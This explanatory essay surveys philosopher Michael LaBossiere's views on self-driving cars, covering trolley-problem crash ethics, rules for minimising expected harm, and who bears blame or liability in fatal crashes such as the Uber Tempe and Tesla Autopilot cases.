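# Michael LaBossiere on self-driving cars, crash ethics and trolley problems

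## Michael LaBossiere and his writing on driverless cars

Michael LaBossiere is an American philosopher who teaches at Florida A&M University in Tallahassee and writes short essays for general readers on a site called A Philosopher's Blog. He has written since at least 2014 about driverless cars, meaning cars in which no human is responsible for steering or braking in real time. Philosophers were arguing that year about what such a car should do when it cannot avoid hitting someone, and at least one thought the question had no correct answer. LaBossiere thought the answer was easy, and he worried more about the people who drive ordinary cars and about the data that driverless cars would collect.

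### Career and way of writing

Michael C. LaBossiere began his career at Florida A&M University in 1993, the year he finished his doctorate at Ohio State University, according to his faculty page. He became a full professor in 2009 and teaches ethics, metaphysics and epistemology (the theory of knowledge). His interest in AI dates to debates he took part in as a college student in the 1980s. His academic work on AI is mostly about the machines themselves. For instance, his chapter in the collection *Robot Ethics 2.0* (2017) discusses how one might test whether an artificial being has moral status, that is, whether it matters morally for its own sake. None of the publications on the university's list is about cars, which he writes about on his blog.

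LaBossiere's blog essays are brief and full of jokes, and he sometimes uses the jokes to make his argument. On whether it would be wrong to enslave a self-driving car, he replies that a car that was a person should join the rest of us in bad jobs at lousy pay. He is making a serious claim, that a person-like machine should be treated as persons are, but he doesn't defend it. Such passages are worth reading, though they aren't worked-out theories.

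He also rewrites and reposts old essays, including a 2012 piece on beetles that engineers had wired for remote control and the essay most relevant here, *Data Driven, Revisited*. The new version is undated but was online by 15 May 2026. In it, LaBossiere looks back at what he thought in 2014, when driverless cars seemed "just around the corner", and comments on it now that they run on some streets and public attention has moved to AI.

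He does not reprint the 2014 text or mark what he changed, so the essay gives his present account of what he thought then. His tenses are a slight clue to which views he still holds. He uses the past tense for his judgement that crash choices were an easy matter and for the main statement of his worry about data, but the present tense for the comparison with drunk and distracted drivers. He adds that he still has concerns about driverless cars, without saying which. Since he does not take back the 2014 answer on crashes, it seems fair to treat it as still his, though he may not have gone back to the question.

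LaBossiere worried little about how self-driving cars should choose whom to harm in a crash. He thought the "easy and obvious" solution was to harm the fewest people, although he grants that working this out in practice would be a bit of a challenge. Cars with drunk or distracted humans at the wheel worry him more than self-driving ones. He says his actual worry in 2014 was data, above all the data that Google would gather through its vehicles. These concerns did not put him off self-driving cars. He dislikes driving, gets lost easily and is careful with money, so an affordable self-driving truck would have suited him perfectly.

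### The trolley problem

The phrase "easy and obvious" was provocative because most writers on the subject bring up a puzzle, the trolley problem. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* says the problem is often the first thing to come up in discussions of the ethics of autonomous cars. *Beyond the Trolley Car* goes further, saying it is almost impossible to read about the topic without encountering some version of the problem.

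The British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in a 1967 paper on abortion and the doctrine of double effect. According to that doctrine, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm deliberately as a means. In one of Foot's examples, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on the first track and one man on the second, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it takes. Most people agree that the driver should steer towards the one man.

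Foot compared this with the case of a judge who can stop a murderous riot only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Here too one death would prevent several, yet most people think the judge must not do it. Foot explained the difference by saying that our negative duties not to injure people are generally stricter than our positive duties to help them. The tram driver will kill somebody whichever way he steers, so he faces a conflict between negative duties and should do the smaller injury. The judge would be breaking a negative duty by killing the innocent man to carry out a positive duty to protect the others from the rioters.

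The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who gave the trolley problem its name in 1976, later challenged this explanation with a case that replaces the driver with a bystander standing next to a switch. If the bystander does nothing, they let five people die. If they throw the switch, they kill one person. On Foot's account, throwing the switch should be forbidden because it breaks a negative duty for the sake of a positive one, but most people think the bystander may do it.

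Thomson's other famous case takes place on a footbridge over the track. The only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off the bridge into its path. Again one person would die and five would live, but this time most people say no to pushing him. Radiolab's *Driverless Dilemma* (2023) says that most of us would sacrifice one person to save five, but that we become much less sure if we have to do the killing ourselves.

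The trolley problem, properly speaking, is the question of why killing one person to save several seems permissible in some cases but not in others when the numbers are the same, rather than whether to pull the lever. The doctrine of double effect offers one possible answer. The man on the bridge is the means of stopping the trolley, whereas the rescue would go just as well if the man on the side track weren't there. Philosophers have not agreed on an answer, and Thomson herself decided in 2008 that the bystander may not throw the switch after all.

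Popular retellings usually include only the lever case. *Beyond the Trolley Car*, for example, credits the thought experiment to Foot but puts "you" at the lever, which makes it Thomson's bystander case. The difference matters because a car speeding towards a group of pedestrians is in roughly the position of Foot's tram. Whatever is steering it will hit someone, so it isn't a bystander. Fewer people object to counting lives in the driver's case than in the other two, which is some support for LaBossiere's confidence. The footbridge case counts against him, at least if he means the fewest-harmed rule to hold everywhere, because a rule based only on the number of people harmed would require us to push.

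### From trolleys to tunnels

Driverless cars change the trolley problem in two ways. Engineers decide how the car will respond to an emergency, or at least how it will learn to respond, long before the emergency happens, whereas a human driver reacts, well or badly, in a fraction of a second. The car also has someone inside who could be in danger, while in the standard trolley cases nobody on board is.

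The philosopher Jason Millar included both changes in what he called the tunnel problem, which he describes in *Should your robot driver kill you to save a child's life?* in The Conversation. You are travelling in an autonomous car along a single-lane mountain road and are about to enter a narrow tunnel. A child tries to run across the road, trips, and falls in the centre of the lane. The car can either carry on and kill the child or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill you. Millar thinks there is no ethically "correct" answer.

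The rule of harming the fewest people produces a tie when there is one life on each side. LaBossiere does not discuss the tunnel case in *Data Driven, Revisited*, so he may not have had such a case in mind when he called the solution obvious.

Millar was mainly interested in who should decide. In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma*, published in June 2014, the year LaBossiere first wrote about the cars' data, Millar complained that surprisingly little of the debate addressed this question. He compared the situation to medicine, where doctors leave certain hard choices to patients because patients have to live with them. He thought the buyer of a driverless car should likewise be able to choose its "ethics package", and that a setting imposed by the manufacturer would alienate people from their own moral convictions.

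Robohub, a robotics website, polled its readers on the tunnel case and reported the results in *My autonomous car, my safety*. In the poll, 64% wanted the car to go straight on and kill the child, and 36% wanted it to swerve. Almost half called the choice easy. The respondents were readers of a specialist site who chose to answer, so the percentages are weak evidence of what the general public thinks. But they do show that many people can find a question easy even when more than a third of the group disagrees with the rest, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on LaBossiere's sense that the matter is obvious.

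Roger Crisp, writing on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, accepted something like Millar's conclusion but not his reason for it. Millar would rule out some programs, such as one that swerves only to avoid males. Crisp asked why the owner's convictions should count within a certain range but not outside it. He thought it simpler to suppose that the tunnel case has a right answer that we don't know. On this view, we know enough to exclude the sexist program, and we let people choose among the remaining options because nobody can show which is correct.

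Crisp then argued that, other things being equal, a driverless car should kill its user rather than an innocent person in the road. He reasoned from the case of an ordinary driver at the tunnel. Some people will say that driving on is unjust killing, and others that the driver has no duty to sacrifice herself for a child whose presence on the road is not her fault. Hardly anyone will say that she does wrong by swerving and giving up her own life, so a driver who wants to minimise her chance of acting wrongly should swerve. Crisp applied the same reasoning to the car. He made an exception for someone who steps out deliberately to force a swerve, if a car could identify such cases.

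Readers of the blog criticized the step from driver to car, and I think they were right to, unless the user has agreed beforehand.

Their objection succeeds unless the user has agreed in advance to be sacrificed. We admire a driver for choosing to swerve and give up her own life, but a passenger whose car swerves has made no such choice. One commenter asked readers to imagine a second child in the passenger seat. An owner who picked the self-sacrificing setting has arguably made the choice that Crisp's argument depends on, but the owner's child, or a stranger in a taxi, has not.

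Another commenter attacked the medical analogy itself. A patient who consents to treatment risks her own body, while a car's owner would also be choosing for the child in the road. The commenter thought a closer parallel would be doctors letting one of two patients who need the same donor organ decide who gets it, and concluded that the decision about cars belongs to government. This objection seems a serious problem for Millar. Writers still disagree about who should decide. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reviews a book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, who hold that the public has to settle whom the cars save and whom they kill.

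### Two distinctions

Much of the confusion about self-driving cars arises because people use "self-driving" for both driverless cars and driver assistance, which is software that steers and brakes while a human supervises and remains the driver. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts vehicles into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the software handles steering and speed together, but the human must watch the road throughout. Level 3 is an awkward middle case, in which the car drives but a human has to take over on request. At Level 4, the car needs no human to take over as long as it stays within the conditions it was designed for, such as a particular city, and at Level 5 it can drive anywhere.

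A product's name doesn't reliably indicate its level of automation. *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* (2026), a blog post openly hostile to the company, points out that the software Tesla sells as self-driving was still a Level 2 system in February 2026, and that California therefore required a human behind the wheel of the company's two-seat CyberCab.

LaBossiere's comparison with drunk and distracted drivers depends on this distinction between driverless cars and driver assistance. A drunk person in a driverless car doesn't control it, but one using driver assistance still has to supervise the software. Driver assistance may also make a distracted driver more distracted. LaBossiere's hope of not having to drive likewise makes sense only for a fully driverless truck.

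The other distinction is between moral responsibility and liability. *Commentary on "Three Scenarios with Self-Driving Vehicles"* defines being morally responsible for an outcome as being the proper object of praise or blame for it. Liability is a legal matter, and someone who did nothing wrong can be liable. For example, an employer may have to pay for an employee's crash even if careful hiring could not have prevented it. Stanford CIS's *When your driverless car crashes, who will be responsible?* quotes Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, who divides liability into three kinds. Criminal liability concerns who is convicted, quasi-criminal liability who gets the speeding ticket, and civil liability who pays for the harm. He adds that one party's liability seldom rules out the liability of others.

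Lawmakers can also assign liability based on the effects it will have, but it makes no sense to assign blame that way. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, first ask whether the law should set manufacturers' liability so as to encourage the development of the cars, and treat the moral question separately. Liability and blame are very different for LaBossiere, who argues in *The Robots of Deon* (2026) that a machine running on imposed programming is neither ethical nor unethical. If he is right, nobody can properly blame the car for a crash, though somebody may still be liable for it.

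When a car with driver assistance crashes, the law has tended to hold the driver responsible. Lancaster University's *Who is liable when a self-driving car kills someone?* reports that this was the outcome in cases up to the time of its writing, even though drivers were making a new kind of mistake by overestimating what an "autopilot" could do. Legal liability doesn't settle how much of the blame for that mistake belongs to the driver and how much to whoever chose the name.

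## What a car should do when a crash cannot be avoided

LaBossiere gives no argument or worked case for his fewest-harmed rule in *Data Driven, Revisited*, but the rule has an obvious appeal. It gives everyone's safety the same importance and doesn't require the car to judge anyone's age or character.

The rule is also easy to apply when the car is empty, as a robotaxi can be between fares. LaBossiere has written that a police robot has only the moral status of property, whereas even the worst criminal is a human being. An empty car that has to hit either a pedestrian or a wall should therefore hit the wall, whatever the repairs cost. The rule is much harder to apply when every option puts people at risk.

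### From a rule to a program

In *The Robots of Deon*, LaBossiere describes three steps programmers could take to make a military robot behave ethically: choose the values, translate them into behaviour, and write the code. For example, to ban the robot from killing civilians, programmers must define "civilian" in terms its sensors can detect, and to make it accept surrender, they must describe what surrendering looks like. The essay doesn't mention cars, so applying it to them is an inference.

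LaBossiere would base the values on the accepted ethics and laws of war rather than try to discover what is truly good, because the task is practical. Car designers who followed the same method would adopt the morality and law that people already accept on the roads. These may differ from the fewest-harmed rule, which is LaBossiere's own view of what is right. We need evidence about what people accept to find out whether they do.

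The rule is also hard to put into practice. A car's cameras may detect a pram but not whether there is a baby in it, or an oncoming van but not how many people are inside. The definition of "harm" has to account for how badly people are hurt, because a car that minimised only the number of people harmed would kill one pedestrian rather than bruise two.

LaBossiere's sample of code has a single condition: if the human is unarmed, do not fire. To follow it, a robot needs to know only whether the human is armed. The fewest-harmed rule requires a car to predict the results of every manoeuvre open to it and then rank them. LaBossiere says rule-following robots would seem to be governed by deontological ethics, which is based on following rules. A car with his crash rule would be an odd example, since its one rule would be to judge manoeuvres only by their outcomes.

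Two of his warnings about military robots also apply to cars. One is that enemy soldiers might pretend to surrender so they can get close to a robot and destroy it. Similarly, Crisp's pedestrian steps out to force a car to swerve. The other is that commanders might switch off a robot's limits through its "ethics preferences". A car's owner would have an obvious motive to switch off a setting that might sacrifice the owner.

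### Counting people and counting risk

Suppose that a driverless car comes round a bend and finds three people in the road. If it brakes in a straight line, each of them has a 0.2 probability of serious injury. If it swerves, it will miss all three but endanger one person at the roadside, who has a 0.9 probability of serious injury. (The numbers are invented.)

Simply counting the people at risk favours swerving, since one is fewer than three. Expected harm gives the opposite answer. To calculate it, we multiply each person's probability of injury by the severity of the injury, and add up the results:

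expected harm = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …

Here p is each person's probability of injury and s is the severity. If all the injuries are equally severe, we can set s to 1. Braking then has an expected harm of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, and swerving has an expected harm of 0.9, so the car should brake.

Suppose the car could also steer into a barrier, which would have a 0.5 probability of harming its passenger and would endanger nobody else. The passenger is safe in the other two cases.

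| Manoeuvre | People at risk | Risk to each | Expected harm | Chance that anyone is seriously injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in a straight line | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.488 |
| Swerve to the roadside | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Steer into the barrier | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last column assumes that the three people's injuries are independent, so the chance that all three escape is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512.

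The barrier now has the lowest expected harm. The barrier and the roadside put the same number of people at risk, even though the roadside is nearly twice as dangerous. Braking has the smallest chance of hurting anyone at all, by a very small margin. "Harm the fewest people" could mean minimising any of these three measures.

Expected harm seems the best reading of LaBossiere's rule. Counting the people at risk ignores how likely they are to be hurt, and looking only at the chance that anyone is hurt treats three injuries as no worse than one. LaBossiere doesn't say which reading he means, but he says the rule needs sorting out, so he could accept expected harm.

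The car would still have a hard calculation to make. If the risk to each of the three people in the road were 0.15 instead of 0.2, braking would have an expected harm of 0.45 and would be a better choice than the barrier. So the car would have to estimate probabilities of injury to within a few hundredths, in a fraction of a second, in a situation it had presumably failed to predict.

Minimising harm would raise problems even if the car's estimates were perfect. *The Ethics of Driverless Cars*, a University of Colorado course handout, gives the example of a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The helmet makes that rider less likely to die, so a car that minimises harm would hit them. This seems unfair to the person who took precautions, and it would give riders a reason not to take them.

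LaBossiere has discussed a similar problem with imaginary police robots. He thought a robot's use of statistics about age and sex might be morally wrong even if the statistics were accurate. Designers could make an exception for people who take precautions, but the car would then be following a principle of fairness as well as minimising harm.

### Who should bear the risk

One alternative is to put the passenger first. In Leiter Reports' *Ethics of self-driving cars* (2017), the legal philosopher Brian Leiter predicted that nobody would buy a car that would sacrifice its driver to save others, and that people wouldn't use such cars even if the law required them. In the example above, a car that gave its passenger absolute priority would brake rather than choose the barrier. A much weaker preference would have the same effect, because the barrier's score would rise above braking's 0.6 if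 the passenger counted for more than 1.2 people.

Leiter's prediction is about what people will buy, and it doesn't show that passengers deserve special protection. But it should matter to anyone who cares about how many people are harmed overall. If driverless cars turn out to be safer than human drivers, a crash rule that puts buyers off could lead to more deaths than it prevents. LaBossiere has a particular reason to take the objection seriously, because he worries about drunk and distracted drivers.

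Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan studied these attitudes in 2015 in six online surveys with 1,928 participants in total. The Hastings Center's *Driverless Cars* describes the kinds of choices they used: killing several pedestrians or one, a pedestrian or the car's passenger, and several pedestrians or the passenger. Most participants thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice its passenger when this would save more lives. When the choice was between one passenger and ten pedestrians, 76% took this view, a figure Novella also reports in *Autonomous Cars Sacrificing Their Passengers*.

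Techdirt's *People Support Ethical Automated Cars That Prioritize The Lives Of Others* quotes the researchers' finding that participants still called such cars the most moral but preferred to own one that would protect them. They also disapproved of regulations that would require the sacrifice. In one survey, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 on a scale of 0 to 100 without such a regulation and 21 with it.

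These results support LaBossiere's moral judgement more than his claim that the solution is easy. Most participants agreed with him when one choice would save far more lives, but many said they would avoid a car that acted on that judgement. Leiter's "no one" is too strong, however, partly because robotaxi passengers don't buy the car. The participants were also predicting their own behaviour in 2015, when hardly any could have ridden in a driverless car, and the survey drew attention to a crash setting that a salesperson would be unlikely to mention.

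Edmond Awad and colleagues asked a much larger group about a wider range of crashes in an online experiment called the Moral Machine. In 2018 they reported in *Nature* on about 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. Each decision was a choice between two outcomes of an unavoidable crash. The potential victims differed in number, age, sex, social status and whether they were crossing legally, and some were pets.

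The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Preferences varied by region, and the preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

The preference for saving more lives supports LaBossiere's view, but the preference for the young goes beyond his rule, which counts everyone equally. It also causes a problem for his method of using accepted ethics and law. A 2021 German law forbids driverless cars to weigh human lives by personal characteristics, so designers who followed the majority of players in favoring the young would break it. They would have to choose between popular morality and the law, and his three steps include no way to make that choice.

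There are also reasons not to treat the experiment as a vote. The players were volunteers, and young men were overrepresented among them. The scenarios also stated who would die, so the answers don't show how people would weigh a 0.2 risk to three people against a 0.5 risk to one.

The philosopher Antti Kauppinen defends almost the reverse of passenger priority. He argues that people who voluntarily create a danger, despite having reasonable alternatives, should bear more of the risk. Someone who chooses to travel by driverless car brings a heavy, fast machine onto the road, so the car should, other things being equal, shift risk from bystanders to its user. In the example, this would mean giving the passenger's injuries a weight below 1. If they counted for half, the car should steer into the barrier even if doing so was certain to injure the passenger, because 0.5 is less than 0.6.

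Kauppinen's principle has a better moral basis than passenger priority, since it gives a reason for treating people differently. But it doesn't always count against the passenger. As with Crisp's argument, a child passenger is an exception, and a pedestrian who runs into traffic has also created some of the danger. To follow the principle properly, a car would have to determine how the emergency arose and who could have avoided it, which often takes courts months.

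Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, proposes a rule that would need far less information. Under it, a car should not swerve to avoid a person or vehicle in its path unless it can do so without imposing risks on others. Lawlor defends the rule partly by appealing to the importance of safe spaces. People on a pavement reasonably expect cars to stay off it, and they would lose that security if any car could turn towards them whenever doing so would harm fewer people.

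Under both Lawlor's rule and the expected-harm rule, the car shouldn't swerve to the roadside in the original example. The two rules would give different answers if the risk to the person there fell from 0.9 to 0.3. Swerving would then have a lower expected harm than braking, 0.3 against 0.6, but Lawlor would still object to moving the danger onto someone who had been safe. This is a serious challenge to LaBossiere, because Lawlor reaches his conclusion even assuming that we should divert the trolley to save five people. Someone can therefore accept LaBossiere's view of the standard trolley case and still reject his rule for cars.

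### Whether trolley cases help

LaBossiere (2014) expects old cases to help with new machines because, as he argues in *Drone Ethics is Easy*, technology rarely outpaces ethics, though it easily outpaces the law. Any adequate ethical theory must be able to expand to cover new things, so a theory that a new technology could "break" was already inadequate. We can also argue by analogy that using a drone to look through someone's bedroom window is wrong for the same reason as climbing a ladder to do it.

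He concedes that analogy would fail for a technology completely unlike anything in human experience, but he doubts that one will appear. In a later version of the essay, he includes driverless cars among the new technologies and explains that he doesn't think ethics itself is easy, but that applying it to new technology is not as hard as some people claim. He may have meant something similar when he called the solution to crashes easy.

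In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, John Basl and Jeff Behrends use the name "Trolley Optimism" for the view that trolley cases can and should inform how cars behave in accidents. They describe a car that can avoid a group of pedestrians only by turning and killing one person on the pavement, which resembles the lever case. In their version of the footbridge case, an empty, out-of-control car will hit five pedestrians unless another car, with one passenger, drives into it.

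Basl and Behrends think this optimism overlooks how engineers build the cars. Much of the software comes from machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit many examples, so engineers can't simply insert the right answer for each dilemma. They have to choose a way of training the car and then judge its driving as a whole. A car that handled every trolley case perfectly but braked slightly late for ordinary pedestrians would probably kill more people than one that braked on time but handled trolley cases badly.

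Heather Roff's objection in her Brookings article concerns a mathematical model called a partially observable Markov decision process. A system that uses this model has incomplete information about the state of the world, so it assigns probabilities to the possibilities, such as 0.8 that a shape by the kerb is a pedestrian and 0.2 that it is a sign. It updates these probabilities as new sensor readings arrive, then selects the actions with the highest expected reward over time.

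The designers decide what counts as a reward, and Roff thinks the focus on trolley problems distracts people from those decisions. One such decision is how much delay to accept for a small reduction in risk. The car makes that trade-off throughout every journey, but it may never have to choose between killing one person and killing five.

Engineers seem to find the ordinary cases difficult too. In an article published by the World Economic Forum (2018), a philosopher at Stanford's Center for Automotive Research recalls expecting to discuss whether a car should save its passengers or pedestrians. Lab meetings instead covered how a car should approach a crosswalk, which the philosopher had thought was easy.

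Hölzer notes that the academic literature still concentrates on how a car should distribute unavoidable harm, and cites a 2023 review that dates the first publication to 2014. Most of these scenarios assume that the car's software can determine with certainty that harm is unavoidable, but real software can only estimate this. When an estimate is uncertain, the best response is often to slow down before any dilemma arises.

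Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, discusses whether the comparison is useful for people concerned with real crashes. Nyholm and Jilles Smids had earlier pointed out that trolley cases have outcomes that are known in advance and leave out questions of responsibility. Car designers have to deal with risks and will be held responsible for the results.

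These objections are convincing against anyone who wants to copy answers from trolley cases into a car, but they don't show that the cases are useless. A physicist may study motion without friction even though every real surface has some, and a philosopher can similarly remove uncertainty from a case to see whether some other feature makes a moral difference. A case can serve this purpose even if it is rare.

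Paulo (2023), in *The Trolley Problem in the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, goes further and defends direct analogies between car crashes and trolley cases. He argues that some crashes are similar enough to the bystander and footbridge cases for our judgements about those cases to carry over, so trading one life for several is sometimes permissible. Even for crashes that resemble neither case, he thinks the trolley debate gives us reasons to reject principles that can't account for the difference between the two cases.

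The fewest-harmed rule looks like such a principle. It has the same problem in Basl and Behrends's runaway car case as in the footbridge case, because the second car would have to kill its own passenger, who was in no danger. LaBossiere could reply that he proposed the rule only for a car facing an unavoidable collision, and the second car isn't facing one. That restriction is reasonable, but he would have to explain why it matters by appealing to something other than the number of deaths, which is the same whether or not the second car was already in danger.

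Trolley cases therefore help to test LaBossiere's rule, even if engineers can't use them as instructions. They also reveal a weakness in his argument from analogy. The comparison between a drone and a ladder works because almost everyone agrees that climbing a ladder to look into a stranger's bedroom is wrong. People agree less about when someone may kill one person to save several, so an analogy with such a case leaves the new case disputed too.

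## Who is responsible when a driverless car kills

Driverless cars will sometimes kill people whatever crash rule they follow, and someone will have to answer for those deaths. LaBossiere doesn't discuss who that should be in *Data Driven, Revisited*, but his claim in *The Robots of Deon* that a programmed machine is neither ethical nor unethical has implications for driverless cars.

### Whether the car can be to blame

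LaBossiere gives the example of a military robot programmed not to fire at unarmed people. Someone else imposed this programming, and the robot has no freedom to choose otherwise, even though it seems to spare people out of decency. LaBossiere follows Kant in thinking that a being without this freedom can't act ethically or unethically, so the robot deserves no credit for sparing one person and no blame for killing another. He compares it to an automatic door, which isn't polite when it opens for a customer. The robot has no more choice than the door, though its more complex behaviour might make it look ethical.

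The same reasoning seems to apply to a car that brakes for a child or fails to. This is again an inference, but it fits LaBossiere's view of AI and jobs. He denies that AI steals jobs, because employers choose to use it, and he thinks complaints should go to those employers.

LaBossiere adds that humans may fail the same test and be "meat-bots" with an illusion of ethics, which could undermine his whole argument. None of us chose our genes or our upbringing. If a car is excused because it didn't choose how it was made, a drunk driver might be excused too. LaBossiere needs some difference between the two, but he doesn't give one. One plausible difference is that people can examine the values they grew up with and reject some of them, whereas a car can't reconsider its crash rule.

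Danks and Kirby hold a rival view, which *The AI Responsibility Dilemma* describes and rejects. If a self-driving taxi learns something from its surroundings that its developer didn't have in mind, and then does something nobody expected, they attribute the action mainly to the taxi's "will" and hold the taxi responsible. The essay objects that developers could then escape liability by designing their systems in particular ways, even if other designs were safer. This is a good reason for the law not to blame taxis, but it doesn't show that a taxi can't deserve blame. LaBossiere's argument is more useful here. Engineers may be unable to predict what a trained system will do, but that doesn't show it has a will, since a roulette wheel is also unpredictable and has none.

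Future cars might have more freedom, but we may not want them to. *What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?* argues that, for Kant, a robot could be morally accountable only if it could act immorally, so its builders would have to make wrongdoing a real possibility. The paper concludes that we can't morally want such robots, and should want machines that only simulate moral behaviour. This seems right for cars, because a car that could decide to run someone over would be more reasonable to blame but also more dangerous.

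Courts don't treat machines as culprits either. Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, recalls an American judge's remark that robots cannot be sued, by which the judge meant sued as persons. Casey also describes an accident in San Francisco in December 2017, when a car from Cruise, a General Motors company, tried to change lanes at twelve miles per hour and collided with a motorcyclist. The motorcyclist's lawyer sued General Motors, but the complaint described the car itself as driving negligently. *Machines Without Principals* explains that the law usually treats machines as instruments of people or companies, who answer for them, but warns that fully autonomous machines may strain this arrangement.

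LaBossiere's argument shows only that a driverless car isn't to blame when it kills someone, not that some person must be, so it may be that nobody is. The philosophers Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow have argued that self-learning systems can create such "responsibility gaps", as Markus Kneer notes in a talk abstract posted by Bauer (2026) in *Autonomous Systems, Moral Responsibility and Control Architectures*. We normally blame people for what they could foresee and control, and an engineer may not have been able to foresee or control the manoeuvre that killed someone.

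The gap is probably smaller for cars than this suggests. An engineer who can't predict a particular mistake may still know the car makes that kind of mistake, and somebody decides to put it on the road anyway. If they tested it carelessly, we can blame them for that decision. If they took every reasonable precaution, the death may be nobody's fault, as when a healthy driver has a heart attack at the wheel.

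### The death of Elaine Herzberg

In March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across the road. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, calls this the first recorded case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. The car was driving itself at 39 miles an hour. Its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she was streaming *The Voice* on her phone. The car did not make an emergency stop, and Vasquez braked only after the impact, according to the University of York.

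The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg almost six seconds before the crash. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. The company had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, and had reduced the staff in each test car from two people to one.

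The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's weak safety procedures and poor driver supervision, Arizona's lack of oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did.

In March 2019, a county attorney announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but in 2020 a grand jury charged its employee, Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

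Vasquez certainly did something wrong. Tempe police thought the crash was entirely avoidable had she been paying attention. But Uber made one person, on a long and boring shift, the last protection against software it knew was unfinished. LaBossiere's remarks about AI and employers suggest that he would want to look at the people who made those decisions as well as at Vasquez.

### The supervising human

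In an essay for the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, the philosopher Daniel Story makes the case for blaming someone in Vasquez's position. If a human driver is negligent, and the car would not have hurt anyone otherwise, it seems reasonable to blame the driver for the accident, even if designers or other drivers share the responsibility. Finding fault with Uber doesn't make Vasquez less to blame, because blame isn't a fixed quantity.

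Story thinks such drivers are subject to moral luck, which means that how much we blame people can depend on things they don't control. For example, two safety drivers might both watch television for an entire shift, but only one of their cars comes across a pedestrian, whom its software can't classify. If the car kills the pedestrian, its driver is responsible for a death, even though the other driver was just as careless.

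The argument applies only when an attentive driver could have prevented the crash. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin discuss a scheme that would give users a duty to watch the road and intervene. They think accusing a user of killing someone through inattention would be a kind of defamation if the user never had a real chance to prevent the death. A car that returns control half a second before a collision doesn't give the user that chance. If such users were held responsible, makers could easily avoid responsibility by using a nominal human supervisor.

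There is some evidence that the public would let them. Awad, Levine and Kleiman-Weiner (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people to divide the blame in hypothetical cases where a car had killed a pedestrian. A primary driver shared control of the car with a secondary driver who could step in, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less.

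The researchers concluded that juries might underreact to faulty software, and that national regulation might be better than letting courts set the standards. But the study used short descriptions of invented crashes, while a jury spends weeks hearing evidence about what a company knew. Juries can also find against the maker, as one did in a real case.

### Makers, operators and owners

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver assistance software, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing next to it, and badly injuring her boyfriend. Tesla argued that McGee was to blame because he had his foot on the accelerator and was overriding part of the system.

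A federal jury in Miami decided in August 2025 that McGee was 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. The company's total was about $243 million, including about $43 million of the compensation. Tesla said it would appeal. Godwin's *Non Compos Machinae* describes *Benavides v. Tesla* as one of the first verdicts to hold the company responsible for a death involving Autopilot. Other juries have sided with Tesla and found that drivers who ignored its warnings were mainly responsible.

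Godwin thinks Tesla created a predictable problem by marketing its software in language that may have implied more than the system could do. According to The Robot Report, the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said in 2017 that Tesla let a driver use the system in conditions it wasn't designed for and gave him "far too much leeway" to look away.

LaBossiere calls it an iron law that people will misuse any technology they can misuse. He doesn't apply this law to cars, but it strengthens the case against makers. If so, a company that sells software needing constant supervision should expect customers to stop supervising it. He has also argued that a company running a virtual reality game has a moral obligation to protect players from harassment by other players, much as a casino would. The harasser is still in the wrong, but so is a company that could have limited the harassment and didn't.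 Similarly, McGee's negligence doesn't excuse Tesla if the company could have stopped the system from working on that road.

Makers are even better candidates for responsibility when nobody in the car is supposed to supervise it. Story credits his colleague Patrick Lin with the point that designers can be responsible for bad design choices, and adds that designers have time to think, unlike a driver in an emergency. But a fatal crash doesn't necessarily mean the maker designed the car badly, since even a very good car will have some.

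The company that operates a fleet of robotaxis may not be the one that made them. The operator decides which streets the cars use, whether they go out in fog and how often someone cleans the sensors, so it can be at fault for a crash even if the maker isn't. There is also an argument for making it pay when it has done nothing wrong. The legal scholar Gregory Keating has defended enterprise liability, the principle that a business should bear the cost of the accidents characteristic of its activity, including those that reasonable care wouldn't prevent. The business benefits from exposing other people to the risk and can spread the cost among its customers, so making it pay seems much fairer than leaving the cost with one unlucky pedestrian.

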